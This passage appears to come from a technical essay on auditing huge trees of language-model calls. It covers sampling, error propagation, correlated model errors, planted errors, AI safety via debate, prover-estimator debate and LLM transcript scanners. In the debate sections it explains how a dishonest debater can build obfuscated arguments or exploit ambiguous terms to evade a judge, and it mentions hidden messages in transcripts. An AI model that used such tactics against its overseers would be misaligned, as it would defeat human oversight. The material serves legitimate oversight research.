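A decisive error is an error in one call that changes the answer at the root. If the tree contains exactly one, 500 random reviews have a 0.045 per cent chance (500 / 1,111,111) of finding it. For a 95 per cent chance, the reviewer would have to review 95 per cent of the calls, which would take about 44 years. Random sampling can therefore measure how often a system's calls go wrong, but it can't certify a particular answer. To find a single decisive error, a reviewer needs something that points to it, such as an opponent who is rewarded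 for finding mistakes.

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured several models' error rates on random moves, then used the results to choose a model and decide how many votes each move needed. They ran the chosen model, GPT-4.1-mini, twice on 10,000 random moves, and no move failed in both runs. In the full run, however, a few moves had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting to settle. A sample of 10,000 had only about a 1 per cent chance of including any particular move, so it gave a good estimate of the average error rate but little information about rare exceptions.

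### How errors travel up the tree

In an early experiment, the research group EleutherAI gave GPT-3 nested arithmetic problems such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6 and had it work from the inside out, writing down each step. GPT-3 got 66 per cent right at depth 1, 39 per cent at depth 2 and 17 per cent at depth 3, which shows how quickly errors can accumulate. When it answered directly, it got 15, 4 and 2 per cent right at the same depths.

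A single mistake often carried through to the final answer. But if each extra level had been as reliable as the first, accuracy would have been 44 per cent at depth 2 and 29 per cent at depth 3, so the steps must also have become harder for the model.

Those sums formed a single chain, which the model worked through in one response. EleutherAI also tested branching problems, in which each function used two copies of a simpler one. GPT-3 split each problem and combined the results in separate steps. Its accuracy fell faster, from 22.0 to 5.7 to 0.9 per cent. Current models are far better at arithmetic, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

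In arithmetic, a wrong number nearly always makes the next result wrong. In other trees, a parent may notice a wrong subanswer or not need it. Let q be the probability that a wrong subanswer makes its parent wrong, and e the share of leaves that are wrong. The tree has b^d leaves, so e × b^d of them are wrong. To reach the root, each error has to pass through d parents, which happens with probability q^d. The expected number of leaf errors that reach the root is therefore about

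e(bq)^d

Here are the results for the tree with b = 10 and d = 6 if 1 per cent of its leaves, or 10,000, are wrong:

| q | bq | Expected leaf errors reaching the root | Chance that the root is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 156 | 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.64 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1% |

An expected number of 156 means that, on average, 156 leaf errors would each be enough to make the root wrong. The last column is calculated one level at a time, starting from the leaves. If a share x of the calls at one level is wrong, the share wrong at the level above is 1 − (1 − qx)^b.

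Each extra level multiplies the errors that get through when bq is above 1. If bq is below 1, parents stop errors faster than branching adds them.

These calculations assume that leaves fail independently, that q is the same for every parent, that parents make no mistakes of their own, and that errors never cancel out. In practice, q varies widely between parents. It is close to 1 for a parent that adds up ten figures, because one wrong figure makes the total wrong, but close to zero for isolated errors when a parent takes the most common of ten answers.

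In experiments by Yang and colleagues, a sub-agent's false claim reached the final answer in about 40 per cent of cases on one task and 95 per cent on another, which gives a rough idea of q for some parents. With ten subanswers per parent, bq would be about 4 on the first task and 9.5 on the second. The true values may be lower, since a false claim in a summary doesn't always make the next answer wrong.

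*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports "error amplification" values of about 4 to 17 for teams of agents. These values estimate, from token counts, the extra work that coordination failures cause, rather than how often teams fail. In the paper's count of failed tasks, teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

### Independent and shared errors

Developers can reduce e by running each leaf several times and comparing the answers. Meyerson and colleagues kept collecting votes on each move until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability a, and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, the chance of getting all s moves right is

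(1 + ((1 − a) / a)^k)^(−s)

If each vote is right 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance of finishing the 20-disk puzzle without an error is almost zero for k = 1, about 35 per cent for k = 2, and 99.9 per cent for k = 3. The researchers used k = 3, and the system made no errors.

The formula assumes that errors are independent. If clause 14 of the lease sets forty-five days but every copy of call 2a returns sixty because that is the usual figure, the majority vote will also return sixty. Suppose chance causes errors in 0.8 per cent of leaves and a shared misreading causes them in another 0.2 per cent. A majority vote of three then reduces the total error rate from 1 per cent to about 0.22 per cent, and adding more copies can't bring it below 0.2 per cent.

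Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two models that judge the same false claim. If they wrongly accept it with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both accept it is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If one model has an error rate of 10 per cent and another has an error rate of 5 per cent, both are wrong at once 0.5 per cent of the time when their errors are independent, and 5 per cent of the time when the first model shares all of the second's errors.

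Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth with

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two models. With φ = 0.391, nine models were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. People disagreed about many of these items too, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings.

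Mathematics problems have clearer answers, but models still fail on the same ones. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all missed the same 17 of 330 competition problems, or 5.2 per cent (95 per cent interval 3.0 to 8.1). No method that picks one of their answers can score above 94.8 per cent on that set. An estimate based on correlations between pairs of models was only 2.1 per cent, so a developer who measures only pairs can underestimate how often all the models fail together.

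Gorbett and colleagues found that errors were less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but that both models accepted a false claim almost as often (8.9 per cent against 9.8 per cent). These figures come from probes on the models' activations. With another kind of probe, the rate was slightly higher across families. Using more accurate models may not help either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that their errors are more strongly correlated.

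A shared source can also mislead many calls at once. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) introduced errors into six arrangements of cooperating agents. When one agent received the error, average accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points. When every agent that used the shared input received it, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points. More agents received the error in those runs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the error being shared. Still, it suggests that a mistake in text given to many calls, such as a summary of the lease's definitions, deserves more attention than a mistake in one leaf.

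Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge opposite claims separately, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. After correcting for models' tendency to say yes, they found that this check exposed between 30 and 78 per cent of the false claims that two models both accepted in their written answers. The check can't expose a model that consistently gets the comparison backwards.

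Random sampling catches shared errors better than voting does, because a shared error recurs across calls. If 1 per cent of the calls in the tree treat working days as calendar days, a random sample of 299 calls will probably include at least one of them. The reviewer still needs the definition on page 3 to recognize the mistake.

### Sampling by depth and influence

A reviewer can use the same 500 reviews more effectively by choosing calls that are more likely to affect the root. Suppose every call has the same error rate e. An error k levels below the root reaches it with probability q^k, and that level has b^k calls, so it contributes about e(bq)^k errors at the root. With b = 10 and q = 0.1, all seven levels contribute equally.

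The top three levels contain only 111 calls. A reviewer could check all of them in just over nine hours, which would cover 43 per cent of the errors expected to reach the root. Using the other 389 of the 500 reviews on the next level would raise this to 48 per cent. Spreading all 500 evenly over the tree would cover 0.045 per cent.

This advantage depends on parents stopping most errors. With q = 0.5, the top three levels account for only 0.16 per cent of the errors expected to reach the root, while the leaves account for 80 per cent. So many errors would reach the root that the developer would do better to improve the calls than to review more of them.

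Depth is only a rough guide to a call's importance, because two calls at the same level can differ greatly. The intervention test described earlier measures how much one subanswer affects its parent. Multiplying these effects along the path to the root approximates each call's influence on the root answer. Measuring every call separately would take too many runs, but calls created by the same line of code can often share an estimate.

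When code combines the subanswers, an auditor can measure a subanswer's influence without running a model, by changing its stored label and rerunning the code. In the published run that listed pairs of users, 131 users qualified, so a wrong label that made one more user qualify would add 131 false pairs. In another run that Zhang and colleagues describe, the task was to find which of two categories was more common in a list of 3,182 questions. One wrong label there would change the answer only if the counts were nearly equal.

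With b = 10 and q = 0.1, each of the seven levels has a total influence of 1, so all the calls together have a total influence of 7. If a reviewer makes 500 random draws, with probability proportional to influence, and finds no bad calls, then with 95 per cent confidence bad calls account for less than 0.6 per cent of the total influence. The expected number of errors that reach the root is then below 0.006 × 7, or about 0.04. Many draws fall on the same few calls near the root, so the reviewer needs to read only about 345 different calls.

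This result provides much more information about a particular answer than an ordinary random sample does, but it is only as reliable as the influence estimates. If the auditor assigns an influence of one in a million to a leaf that decides the answer, the sample will almost certainly miss that leaf.

A call can also look faulty because it received faulty subanswers. Yu and colleagues scored how much each agent's work had deteriorated, then subtracted the part they could attribute to earlier agents. In runs where they had disabled one agent, this method identified that agent 77 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for choosing the agent whose work had changed most. In a related test, restoring the instructions of only the agent the method selected raised accuracy from about 17 to 31 per cent, close to the undamaged system's 32 per cent. The method needs a run of the undamaged system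 for comparison, so it suits developers repairing a system better than auditors checking a single answer.

### Correcting for unequal sampling

If reviewers check influential calls more often, the share of bad calls in their sample is no longer a fair estimate for the tree. To correct it, they have to record πᵢ, the probability that call i enters the sample. For a tree of N calls, the estimated share of bad calls is

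(1 / N) Σ 1/πᵢ

where the sum covers only the bad calls that the reviewers found. A bad call with a one in a hundred chance of selection counts as a hundred calls, because on average 99 others like it went unread.

In an invented tree of 10,000 calls, an auditor classes 1,000 as influential:

| Group | Calls | Reviewed | πᵢ | Bad calls found | Estimated bad calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influential | 1,000 | 400 | 0.4 | 20 | 50 |
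| Other | 9,000 | 90 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |

The reviewers found 21 bad calls in 490 reviews, or 4.3 per cent. Corrected for each call's chance of selection, the estimate is 150 bad calls out of 10,000, or 1.5 per cent. Two-thirds of that estimate comes from a single bad call, so it is very uncertain. Reviewing more of the less influential calls would make the estimate more reliable but leave less time for the influential ones. The correction fails if some calls could never be selected, because the sample then contains no information about them.

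### Repeated subquestions

Large trees often contain the same question many times. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeats earlier experiments on recursive language models, describes a run in which DeepSeek v3.2 spent more than 12 minutes on one question, launching new calls to verify answers it had already extracted.

If two calls have the same subquestion, context and answer, a reviewer needs to read only one. Suppose 300,000 of the tree's 1,111,111 calls repeat one of 200 subquestions, such as what "days" means in the lease, and each subquestion always gets the same answer. Then 200 reviews cover 27 per cent of the tree. If identical subquestions get different answers, at least one answer is probably wrong or the subquestion is ambiguous. A program can flag these conflicts without a reviewer.

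A developer can also store the first answer and reuse it whenever the subquestion comes up again. This saves calls, but a bad answer then affects every call that uses it, so the stored answer is worth checking carefully. Reuse also removes the conflicts between repeated answers that would have revealed a chance error.

### Planting known errors

The sampling formulas so far assume that a reviewer recognizes every bad call, which Ought's judges clearly did not. If a reviewer detects a share r of them, the chance of finding at least one in n reviews falls to

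1 − (1 − rp)ⁿ

With r = 0.5 and p = 1 per cent, the reviewer needs 598 reviews instead of 299 for a 95 per cent chance.

An auditor can measure r by secretly adding calls with known errors to the review queue. The software alters copies of real calls, so the planted errors never affect the tree's answer. If reviewers catch 28 of 40 planted errors, r is about 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 53 to 83 per cent. The auditor should also add calls known to be sound, to measure f, the share of good calls that reviewers wrongly reject. If reviewers reject a share s of the ordinary calls in a random sample, the corrected estimate of the share that is bad is

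p = (s − f) / (r − f)

Suppose reviewers reject 17 of 500 ordinary calls (3.4 per cent), and that they catch 70 per cent of faulty calls (r) and wrongly reject 2 per cent of sound ones (f). The corrected estimate of the share of faulty calls is about 2.1 per cent. More than half of the rejections are false alarms, so a second reviewer should check each rejected call against its sources.

The planted errors have to resemble real ones. An auditor can easily change "sixty" to "forty-five" in a subanswer, and a reviewer with page 61 open will probably notice. But a reviewer who catches nine in ten of these changes may still miss most omissions, such as a root call with no subquestion about when a notice takes effect. The auditor should also plant omissions, by deleting a necessary subquestion from a copy of a parent call, and calculate their detection rate separately.

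## Following a disagreement down to one call

A random sample will probably miss the one bad call that decides an answer, and training can miss it too. In iterated amplification, an error deep in the tree may lie in a part that training never visits. Paul Christiano made this point in an exchange with Irving about AI safety via debate, which they proposed with Dario Amodei in 2018. In debate, two AI systems defend different answers and a person decides which made the better case. A debater who gains by exposing an error has a reason to steer the argument towards it. This was Christiano's main argument for debate in 2015.

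### From the root to one leaf

Auditors can use the same idea on a finished tree. The tree of 1,111,111 calls from the previous section has ten subquestions per parent and six levels below the root. A defender accepts the root's answer, and a challenger says it is wrong. The challenger names one of the root's ten subanswers as the source of the mistake. If the defender stands by that subanswer, the dispute moves to the call that produced it, and the challenger chooses again. After six choices they reach a single leaf, and a human judge checks it against its source.

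Each choice among ten gives about 3.3 bits, so six choices give about 20 bits, enough to identify one leaf in a million. The judge needs perhaps five minutes instead of 46 years. A tree with ten times as many leaves would take one more choice.

The root can be right even if a leaf is wrong, because a call above the leaf may not have used its answer. The software can test whether the error affected the root by correcting the leaf and rerunning the six calls above it, several times if their answers vary.

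A parent may receive ten correct subanswers and combine them badly, so the challenger must be able to stop at any parent and dispute whether its answer follows. The challenger should also be able to point out a missing subquestion. In the lease example, where clause 31 delays the effect of every notice, the challenger would stop at the root and quote page 140. Irving noted that a person may struggle to ask the subquestion that reveals a flaw in an amplification tree, but a challenger who already knows about the clause can go straight to it.

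A dishonest defender can exploit an ambiguous phrase like "sixty days" by choosing working days or calendar days, whichever suits the current stage of the dispute. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, suggest saving a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, so that the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about the later dispute. For a stored tree, the software could restore call 2a's original context and ask whether "sixty days" meant working days or calendar days.

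Beth Barnes, who studied debate at OpenAI, told AI safety podcast host Filan that one path can reveal a property of the whole tree. But a debater's win is evidence for its answer only if the opponent raises the relevant criticisms. Suppose a root answer has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong, and a challenger finds nine in ten decisive errors and never wins with a false objection. If the challenger finds nothing, the chance that the answer is wrong falls to about 6 per cent. If the challenger could find only half of decisive errors, the chance would fall only to 25 per cent.

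### Two servers and a referee

Computer scientists worked out a precise version of this procedure for cloud computing. A customer wants servers to run a long program, but can't afford to rerun it to check the result. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011), Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum showed how the customer can get the right result if at least one server is honest. Their later journal article, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), gives the approach its usual name. With two servers, it works like this:

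1. Each server runs the program and reports a result. If the results match, the customer accepts them.
2. If they differ, each server sends a hash of the program's complete state, including its memory, at the halfway point.
3. If the hashes match, the search moves to the second half of the run. If they differ, it moves to the first half. The servers then send hashes for the middle of that half, and so on.
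4. The search ends at a single step, with matching states before it and different states after it. The customer acts as referee, carries out that step, and accepts the result of the server that got it right.

The hashes prevent a server from later substituting a different memory state, because finding one with the same hash is impractical. Each round halves the search, so searching a run of a trillion steps takes about 40 rounds. Canetti and colleagues built a prototype called Quin for ordinary Windows programs and found it practical on live cloud servers.

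Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little a judge has to read. They represent a computation as a circuit of s gates, each of which works out one bit from two others. One debater writes down the value of every gate, and the other names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the name of the gate, its value and its two inputs, for a total of at most

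log₂(s) + 3 bits

A circuit with about a million gates needs 23 bits. The researchers prove that every problem debate can decide efficiently needs only a logarithmic number of bits, but they assume debaters with unlimited computing power. The number of bits is also a poor measure of a person's effort, since answering one yes-or-no question about a lease may require reading several pages.

### When a step is a judgement

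Refereed delegation relies on assumptions that hold for ordinary programs but may fail for a tree of model calls:

| Assumption | Calls that make judgements |
|---|---|
| A step gives the same result every time. | Random sampling can give two honest parties different answers. |
| Both parties run the same program. | Two honest parties may split a question in different ways. |
| At least one party is honest and computes every step correctly. | Two copies of a model may make the same mistake, so no dispute begins. |
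| The referee can carry out one step correctly. | A person may misjudge a step, especially without its surrounding context. |

Developers can partly satisfy the first assumption by storing the exact model and software, along with the random numbers used in sampling. A referee could then rerun call 3a to check whether it returned the recorded date. But if the model misread 2/12, an exact rerun will repeat the error. Refereed delegation can establish that a program ran as specified, but someone still has to decide which date the letter means.

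Shared mistakes are harder to repair. In refereed delegation, an honest server follows the program and so gets the right result, but an honest model can still be wrong. If both parties wrongly answer that clause 14 sets sixty days, they have no disagreement to trace, and the judge will never see page 61.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

An honest server also knows which way to search, because it has run every step. A debater may know that a conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano reported this problem in 2020 after experiments in which people debated physics questions before judges who knew less physics. The dishonest side could often build what Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

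Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. A dishonest debater says it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, choosing X so that the two ranges seem equally likely to contain one. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but can't tell which. The dishonest debater can split each range again, and the honest debater still has to guess.

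The same trick can work without large numbers. To defend a false claim F, choose a statement A that is about 50 per cent likely to be true, and assert two things:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

If A is false, the first assertion is wrong. If A is true, the second is wrong, because F is false. Exactly one is wrong, but someone unsure about A can't tell which. Barnes and Christiano show how to split both assertions again, giving four assertions, exactly one of which is wrong.

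After twenty rounds, the argument has 1,048,576 assertions and one error. An assertion picked at random is about 99.9999 per cent likely to be right, but the conclusion is false. A challenger who has to guess is no more likely to find the error than a reviewer who opens a leaf at random.

Suppose an honest debater presents an argument of a million steps, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. The probability that every step is correct is about 37 per cent (0.999999^1,000,000). To raise it to 95 per cent, each step would need an error rate of about one in 20 million. The judge can't tell these cases apart by checking a few steps, because nearly every step looks sound in each case.

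Real disputes become difficult long before a million steps. Barnes and Christiano published two honest physics arguments whose trees each had about 30 nodes with less than half of the tree worked out. To favor the honest side, the judge often needed at least 99 per cent confidence in a leaf, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. If 30 independent steps each have a 99 per cent chance of holding, they all hold about 74 per cent of the time. At 96 per cent each, that falls to 29 per cent.

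The problem also affects amplification. In a reply to a reader, Barnes said its equivalent there is a tree that contains questions the model doesn't know how to answer. Without unpacking the whole tree, an overseer can't always distinguish it from a good decomposition that gives the right answer.

The original theory of debate avoided this difficulty by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the error. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, people can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have the resources to verify.

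### Writing the whole argument out

One response is to require an argument short enough for a debater to write in full, so that the opponent can read every step and find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, prove that this can work with very little human judgement. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater needs only a reasonable amount of computation and the judge needs much less. The honest debater can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

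They treat the argument as a program of T steps, some of which require a human judgement. In the table, S is the memory the program uses, l is the length of a question put to a person, and K measures sensitivity to small changes in human judgement. O(…) describes how fast a quantity grows, ignoring constant factors.

| Type of debate | Honest debaters' work | Judge's time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
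| Fixed human answers, halving the run each round | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
| Fixed human answers, with cross-examination | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |
| Varying human answers, with cross-examination | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) |

In the second row, debater A writes out the whole run, debater B names one faulty step, and the judge checks it. Cross-examination lets the judge question separate copies of the debaters, which can't coordinate their answers. The same approach works when A also has to devise the solution and justify it, as long as humans could have verified the justification with extensive checking.

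The third row allows people to disagree. The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. A leaves out a study and estimates a 3/4 probability that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If B objects, the judge asks a group of people. A wins if the proportion who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

The theorem requires the program to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if the probability of a yes changes by at most ε for each human judgement, the probability of the final answer changes by less than Kε. The method saves judgements only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T, the number of steps, but K can be as large as T when the steps are highly sensitive to one another.

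A number of judgements that doesn't grow with T can still be very large. The published protocol sets d = 150K and asks for

192 × d² × ln(100)

judgements of the disputed step. With K = 1, that is about 20 million, because A's estimate has to be accurate to within 1/600. The correct side then wins with probability of at least 3/5, and repeating the debate can raise this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked this theorem with the proof software Lean, using different constants. The result describes how costs grow and isn't a practical budget for human reviewers.

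It also assumes that debaters can accurately predict human judgements and that those judgements are a sound standard. The researchers leave open what happens when people give wrong answers to some questions.

The case for using two debaters was that well-known theorems about checking a single prover don't hold when a program consults a black box, such as human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) nevertheless develops single-prover protocols for such programs, so a second debater may not always be necessary.

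The argument in a stored decomposition tree is already written down, so a challenger with enough computing power can read all 1,111,111 calls, using roughly as much computation as it took to produce them, and then show the judge the worst one. Obfuscation is therefore less of a problem for a complete transcript than for a tree that expands only where someone asks. It is still a problem if a leaf asserts something nobody can check, such as that a huge range of numbers contains no factor of RSA-2048.

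### Putting probabilities on subclaims

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol meant for arguments too large to write out, in which the opponent doesn't have to locate the error. The prover, Alice, splits a claim into q subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability to every possible combination of true and false subclaims. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. That subclaim becomes the next claim to split, and the process repeats until it reaches the bottom level, where a person judges the subclaim.

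Alice scores points when Bob's probability for a claim conflicts with his probabilities for its subclaims and she has predicted the direction of the error. Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the stakes rise each round. In the last round, the human judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities.

Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false and nobody knows which. Bob can say that the main claim is false and give each subclaim a 10 per cent chance of being false. Alice picks one. It is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is only 10 percentage points off. If she hides the error again at the next level, his estimate is off by at most about 1 point. Alice can no longer win just because Bob can't find the flaw.

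But Bob could use the same probabilities against an honest argument that needs all ten subclaims to be true. He would be only slightly wrong about each subclaim but completely wrong about the conclusion. The researchers therefore require honest arguments to be stable. A decomposition is ρ-stable if the parent's answer changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subanswer has at most an ε chance of being wrong.

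Here are three ways a parent might combine ten subanswers. The last column gives the average payoff guaranteed to an honest Alice, 1/ρ^(d+1), in a tree with d = 6 if every parent uses the same method.

| How the parent decides | ρ | Honest Alice's guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Needs all ten to be true, and all are | 10 | 1/10,000,000 |
| Needs at least six, and seven are true | 3.5 | about 1/6,400 |
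| Needs at least six, and all ten are true | 2 | 1/128 |

In the last row, the parent's answer changes only if at least five of the ten subanswers change. With 10 per cent doubt about each subanswer, Bob can make five fail together at most 20 per cent of the time, so ρ is 2. A tiny payoff is a weak training signal, because a developer may need a huge number of debates to distinguish honesty from dishonesty.

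The main theorem has two parts:

- Completeness: if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her decomposition is ρ-stable, she can guarantee an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however powerful Bob is. If the conditions each hold with probability 1 − γ, the guarantee covers at least 1 − 2γ of questions.
- Soundness: for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can hold her average payoff to at most c/ρ^(d+1) + η, where c is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a small allowance. This works even if her decomposition is unstable or obfuscated.

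Bob may need a circuit of size O(q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²), where n is the length of the question and each gate can call Alice's model. In a second theorem, Alice trains against a Bob who adapts to her. If both conditions hold nearly always, she ends up answering more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, for a small ε that the developer chooses.

η has to be smaller than the payoff for honesty, so Bob's bound grows at least as fast as ρ^(2d), while the number of leaves is q^d. For deep trees, the theorem guarantees Bob less work than reading every leaf only when ρ² is below q, which means ρ below about 3.2 for ten subclaims. The factor 2^(3q) is also about a billion at q = 10, so adding subclaims makes Bob's task exponentially harder, even though more independent evidence makes an argument more stable.

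The lease example shows which arguments the protocol excludes. The root needs the right clauses, notice period and date, so one mistake can change its answer. An honest defender could lose with a correct but delicate argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish such arguments from equally delicate false ones. They suggest that debaters could give computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

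An earlier version of their main theorem defined stability incorrectly, using probabilities conditional on other subclaims. The July 2026 revision corrects this by limiting how much each subclaim's overall probability can change.

### Objections and a training experiment

Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), and Barnes replied there that it should not change anyone's view of the obfuscation problem much. A judge could always stay safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes wanted a way to accept large, delicate arguments when the debaters could find a flaw if one existed. Mathematicians can often do this with a proof, because their concepts let them judge quickly whether a proposed lemma is right. Irving agreed with this assessment.

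Another reader asked what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the protocol assumes debaters with similar knowledge and abilities, such as two copies of one model. If Alice is much stronger, she may be able to hide things from Bob. This makes it hard for an auditor to choose a challenger, because a copy of the tree's model is the most likely to have the same knowledge as the tree's calls, but also the most likely to share their mistakes.

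Even if suitable probabilities exist, Bob has to learn them. The proof constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers, but nobody has those answers for the questions debate is meant to settle. The proof therefore shows that Bob can be small enough, but it doesn't show that ordinary training will produce him.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train both the prover and the estimator on reading-comprehension questions about long passages. They used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and had larger models judge the final claims. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent in the main experiment, and the prover's average reward stayed near or below zero. In a sample transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, one subclaim had no direct connection to the claim above it, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50 per cent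 at every level.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, but their evidence doesn't rule out that the models were too weak. The smallest prover barely changed during training, so the experiment couldn't show how a capable, well-trained prover would behave. The debates were also shallow and contained no deliberately hidden flaws. The result does show that a theorem about the best strategies doesn't guarantee that training will produce them.

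### A defensible answer and an accurate record

Disputes test whether someone can defend an answer, which may have little to do with how the system reached it. Barnes and Christiano point out that even an honest debater may have to present an argument that doesn't follow the debater's own reasoning. An expert may recognise an answer from experience, then construct a longer explanation for a judge who lacks that experience.

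Root B is the version of the lease tree's root that relies on what leases usually allow. Its answer would survive a dispute because, in the original lease, clause 14, rider 3 and the letter all support "yes". A challenger could follow every branch to the source pages without finding an error, so the judge would accept the answer even though root B ignored its subanswers.

Even if a transcript faithfully records that call 3a misread the date, a competent challenger would still defeat the root's answer at page 396.

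*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debate transcript can also reveal information that nobody wanted disclosed, even when the moves are honest and within the rules. Correct answers therefore don't rule out the hidden messages discussed earlier.

To test the record itself, the parties have to dispute a claim about how the calls behave. The defender might claim that root B's answer depends on call 3, and the challenger could propose the intervention test described earlier. Root B's answer stays yes in that test, so the defender would lose even though the tenant may leave in March.

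## Using models to read the transcript

Someone must find a problem before anyone can dispute it. No person can read 1,111,111 calls to find one, so auditors have a language model read them first. The model checks each call against written criteria and flags the ones that seem to fail. Software groups the flags, and people check a few of them to estimate how often the model was right.

### A pipeline in use

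UK AISI and Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for this kind of reading. According to AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, it can analyse thousands of transcripts in parallel. It runs scanners, which are automated checks that read part of a transcript and return a result, such as a label or a count. Some scanners search for fixed text, and others ask a language model a question.

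Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, set out a procedure for using the tool. In their example, AI agents had done unexpectedly badly on a set of cybersecurity problems. The last column of the table applies the same steps to an invented lease tree with many thousands of calls:

| Step | Cybersecurity example | Large lease tree |
|---|---|---|
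| 1. Define the purpose | Find out whether the test worked as intended | Find errors that could change the root's answer |
| 2. Organise the logs | Collect 1,247 complete transcripts from four models | Collect every call, with the pages it received |
| 3. Explore them | Read low-scoring runs, in which some agents declined to go on | Read some calls, a few of which confuse working days with calendar days |
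| 4. Refine the question | Did refusals affect the results? | Does every notice period use the lease's definition of "days"? |
| 5. Write the scanner | Sort transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal | Flag any call that counts the wrong kind of day, and quote the line |
| 6. Validate it | Compare its labels with a person's labels on 400 samples | Compare its flags with a solicitor's verdicts |
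| 7. Use the results | Count refusals by model, or rerun the affected samples | Send flagged calls to reviewers |

Dubois and colleagues first searched for the keywords "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed those that were worded differently, so they used a language model instead. The model sometimes continued the cybersecurity task in the transcript instead of grading the transcript. Language-model scanners also sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript, but this happens less often when they have to cite the relevant lines.

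The scanner achieved an F1 score of 0.998 on the validation samples. F1 falls with both missed refusals and false alarms, and a score this high allows only one or two mistakes in 400. It isn't clear which model produced the score, because the guide names GPT-5 as the scanner in one sentence and attributes the score to Claude Sonnet 4 in the next. The researchers then widened one category to include agents that gave up and called the task unsolvable, and checked the new version against the same validation set, though a fresh set would have been a fairer test.

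Refusals are also easy to recognise compared with many errors in a decomposition tree. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) describes a scanner better suited to these trees. It checks whether a model's answer fits its written reasoning, so it could flag call 3a if the reasoning settled on 12 February but the subanswer was 2 December. Its instructions forbid it to assess factual correctness or make claims about the model's internal processes. It would therefore pass a call whose written reasoning fits the answer but played no part in producing it.

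A scanner that reads one call at a time has the same limited view as Ought's judges, so it could miss the confusion over working days. Comparing every call with every other is impractical because 1,111,111 calls make about 617 billion pairs. Ordinary code can narrow the search by extracting every number of days and its source page. A model then only has to compare the calls that mention notice periods.

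### Thousands of flags for one bad call

Suppose a scanner catches 90 per cent of bad calls and wrongly flags 1 per cent of sound ones. If one of the 1,111,111 calls is bad, the scanner raises about 11,100 false flags. A reviewer who reads 500 flags at random will read the bad call with probability

0.9 × 500 / 11,112 ≈ 4 per cent

This is 90 times better than reading 500 calls at random, which finds the bad call 0.045 per cent of the time. It is still a poor way to certify an answer, mostly because of the false-alarm rate. Raising the detection rate from 90 to 100 per cent would increase the chance of finding the bad call to only 4.5 per cent, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 to 0.1 per cent would increase it to about 40 per cent.

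A validation set of a few hundred calls is too small to measure a scanner's false-alarm rate precisely enough. If a scanner raises no false alarms on 400 sound calls, its true rate could still be as high as 0.75 per cent (with 95 per cent confidence), which would mean about 8,300 false flags in this tree.

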